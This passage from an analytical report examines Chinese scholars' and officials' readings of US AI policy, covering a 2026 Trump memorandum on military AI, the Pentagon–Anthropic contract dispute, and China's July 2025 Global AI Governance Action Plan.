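Trump's memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but also sets some limits. The Fudan scholars objected that it does not specify whether Congress, the courts or the president's own officials have the authority to set those limits. They therefore considered the limits "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment".

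This judgement comes close to the question of whether the US can make a promise through executive instruments, although it concerns the 2026 memorandum, not Order 14110. Besides their own reading, the scholars cited Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official at the Council on Foreign Relations, who said the White House had repeatedly acted as if executive power had no constraints. Horowitz also thought the memorandum's rules on who was responsible for AI use had much in common with Biden's. His main doubt was whether officials would follow them.

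The same article describes at length the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of its models and insisted on keeping its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, though a federal court later issued an injunction against the designation. The scholars inferred that AI companies had less and less room to set their own limits in national security work.

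That matters for restraint in use because a company's contract terms could have limited the American military under any president. Trump's memorandum also requires contracts to bar companies from disabling or substantially changing a deployed system without the government's approval. A Chinese analyst who had some trust in American companies' own rules would have had reason to trust those rules less.

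The Fudan scholars also noticed that American agencies had different interests in holding models back. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, while the NSA reportedly went on using an earlier version of Mythos. The scholars thought the NSA would find the model hard to give up because it could find software flaws.

The scholars worried that in a crisis, commanders who trusted AI systems too much might mistake a local incident for a deliberate signal from the other side. They wrote that rivals knew little about how much military AI the other had deployed and had no stable channel for reporting accidents. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced three months later was meant to fill part of that gap.

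### China's plan of 26 July 2025

Chinese officials responded to the American AI Action Plan almost at once. On 24 July 2025, an AFP reporter asked spokesman Guo Jiakun about a plan to "cement U.S. dominance". His reply, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025), was two sentences long and did not name the United States. He said that "our emphasis should not be on confrontation and competition" but on sharing AI's benefits.

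Two days later, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* notes that the conference issued the plan, rather than the Chinese government directly. But the Foreign Ministry published the full text, so the plan had official backing.

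The plan contains 13 points and does not mention the United States. It calls on countries to share technology, open-source software and data, and to help poorer countries build computing power. It describes the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and supports a new UN scientific panel and a new, regular UN dialogue between governments.

The tenth point, on safety, calls for timely risk assessments, a testing system, controls that vary with the level of risk, and shared information about emergencies. It also calls for more research on making AI systems understandable. Under another point, leading countries would set up ways to recognise one another's safety assessments, which could be useful if Washington and Beijing ever wanted to compare tests.

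But China promised no restraint in this plan, which sets no limit on the size of models and does not discuss military AI. It urges countries to build data centres and power supply faster, and government bodies to become "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI. A sceptical American official could dismiss it as talk that commits China to nothing, just as a sceptical Chinese official could dismiss an American statement about safety.

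Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua professor, told the Chinese-language edition of Global Times that the plan rested on development, open cooperation and effective governance. He presented the American lead in advanced models as a reason to cooperate rather than a threat, arguing that China had many settings in which to apply such models and that the two countries would find the best solutions by working together.

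### Was China's plan a response?

Two separate schedules could explain the three-day gap, although the timing suggests a response. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 set a deadline of 22 July for the American plan. The Shanghai conference also took place in July in 2023 and 2026. By 24 July 2025, China had invited representatives from more than 40 countries and international organisations and chosen the theme "Global Solidarity in the AI Era".

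The Chinese plan's main ideas also predated the American plan. Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* on 18 October 2023, twelve days before Biden signed Order 14110. According to Concordia AI, the initiative already called for tests based on risk levels, human control of AI, a larger role for developing countries and talks at the United Nations on an international AI institution.

Outside analysts have made different guesses about Beijing's intentions. Graham Brookie, in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, says the timing of China's plan "is no coincidence", but gives no evidence about how Chinese officials chose it. His colleague Kenton Thibaut sees the plan as part of a strategy China had pursued for years. Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, accepts that the timing may have been a coincidence, and thinks China wrote the plan to win over foreign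 governments.

China had probably settled the substance of its plan before it saw the American one, though officials could still have adjusted the wording in the last three days. They had known since January that a plan for American dominance was due by late July, so they had six months to prepare a contrasting one. The Chinese plan could therefore have been a response to Trump's general policy rather than to the document he published on 23 July.

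### What the statements infer about Washington

Chinese statements about American AI policy support three different inferences, which a single scholar can combine.

| Inference | Who made it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Washington seeks dominance under either party | Scholars in Global Times on Biden's documents, Xiao on both presidents and Fudan University's scholars on Trump | American statements about leading, and Trump's shortening of the review period |
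| Washington cannot keep a promise | Observers in Global Times in 2024 and, about red lines on military AI, Fudan University's scholars in 2026 | An approaching election, and limits that no outside authority clearly enforces |
| Washington has its own reasons to fear advanced AI | Fudan University's scholars in 2026 | The hacking abilities of Mythos and the June order that followed |

The first inference has the most support and is the easiest to make, because both presidents openly said they wanted the United States to lead. But the scholars seldom discussed whether a government that wanted to lead might still delay a dangerous model. The strongest evidence comes from Fudan scholars, who identified a specific choice between safety and speed and showed what Trump gave up on each side.

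The evidence for the second inference is much weaker. The observers in 2024 said only that the future was uncertain, which they could have said before any election. The Fudan scholars made a more specific argument about authority, but they were discussing limits Washington had set for itself. In neither case had the United States promised China anything. A Chinese official might well believe that American promises are worthless, for example because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, but these statements don't show that Chinese officials believe this.

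Evidence for the third inference is recent and mostly about hacking. The Fudan scholars thought Washington officials had come to see frontier models as a danger to the United States as well as a source of national power. This fear could give Beijing some confidence in American precautions even if it didn't trust American promises, because governments usually protect their own banks without outside pressure. But the scholars did not expect the fear to slow new model releases much.

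### How far public statements reveal private beliefs

Foreign Ministry spokespeople speak partly to influence Washington and other governments. In April 2026 spokesperson Guo called American accusations about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The ministry used similarly strong language about Biden's investment order in 2023. Both statements defended Chinese interests, and Beijing would have had reason to make them whatever it believed about American restraint.

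Guo's mild reply on 24 July 2025 also suited the occasion, since China was about to host an international conference on solidarity. The ministry also controls the written record, and in 2023 it left reporters' questions about the missing foreign minister, Qin Gang, out of its published transcripts. If a question doesn't appear in a transcript, that is therefore good but not perfect evidence that nobody asked it.

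Newspaper interviews have a different weakness, because editors choose the experts. Global Times might not have quoted a Chinese scholar who thought Order 14110 showed American restraint, or the scholar might have kept that view private. The newspaper would probably have printed criticism of the order even if few scholars shared it, so its article is weak evidence of how many did.

The Fudan analysis of the June 2026 order may be more informative. It credits Trump with an important security adjustment, which does not help portray Washington as reckless. Fudan's website gives a post on the Chinese platform WeChat as the original, so the analysis was presumably written for readers in China before foreigners saw the English version. Still, it comes from a Chinese state university and relies heavily on American newspapers and think tanks.

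Scholars do not speak for the leadership either, although some are close to policy. Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi sat on an expert committee on AI governance at the Ministry of Science and Technology. Xiao's centre, Tsinghua CISS, says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019. The talks give its scholars unusual knowledge of American thinking, but also a reason to avoid writing anything that would make their American partners stop coming.

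Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to the Foreign Ministry's press conference of 17 July 2026. In the title of his speech, he called for "a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance". A speech to an international audience can show what kind of order China wants others to support, but not how likely Xi thinks an American president is to hold back a model.

An American commentary in Just Security suggests that both governments appear to believe they can deal with AI's risks after gaining a competitive advantage. For China, it infers this from published plans and quotes no Chinese official saying so.

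Chinese officials' silence about the January 2025 revocation would be equally hard to interpret. They might have expected it, because the Republican platform had promised it and Global Times' observers had already questioned whether Biden's policies would last. Or they might have thought the order too weak for its loss to matter, which would fit Xiao's decision to leave it out of her essay.
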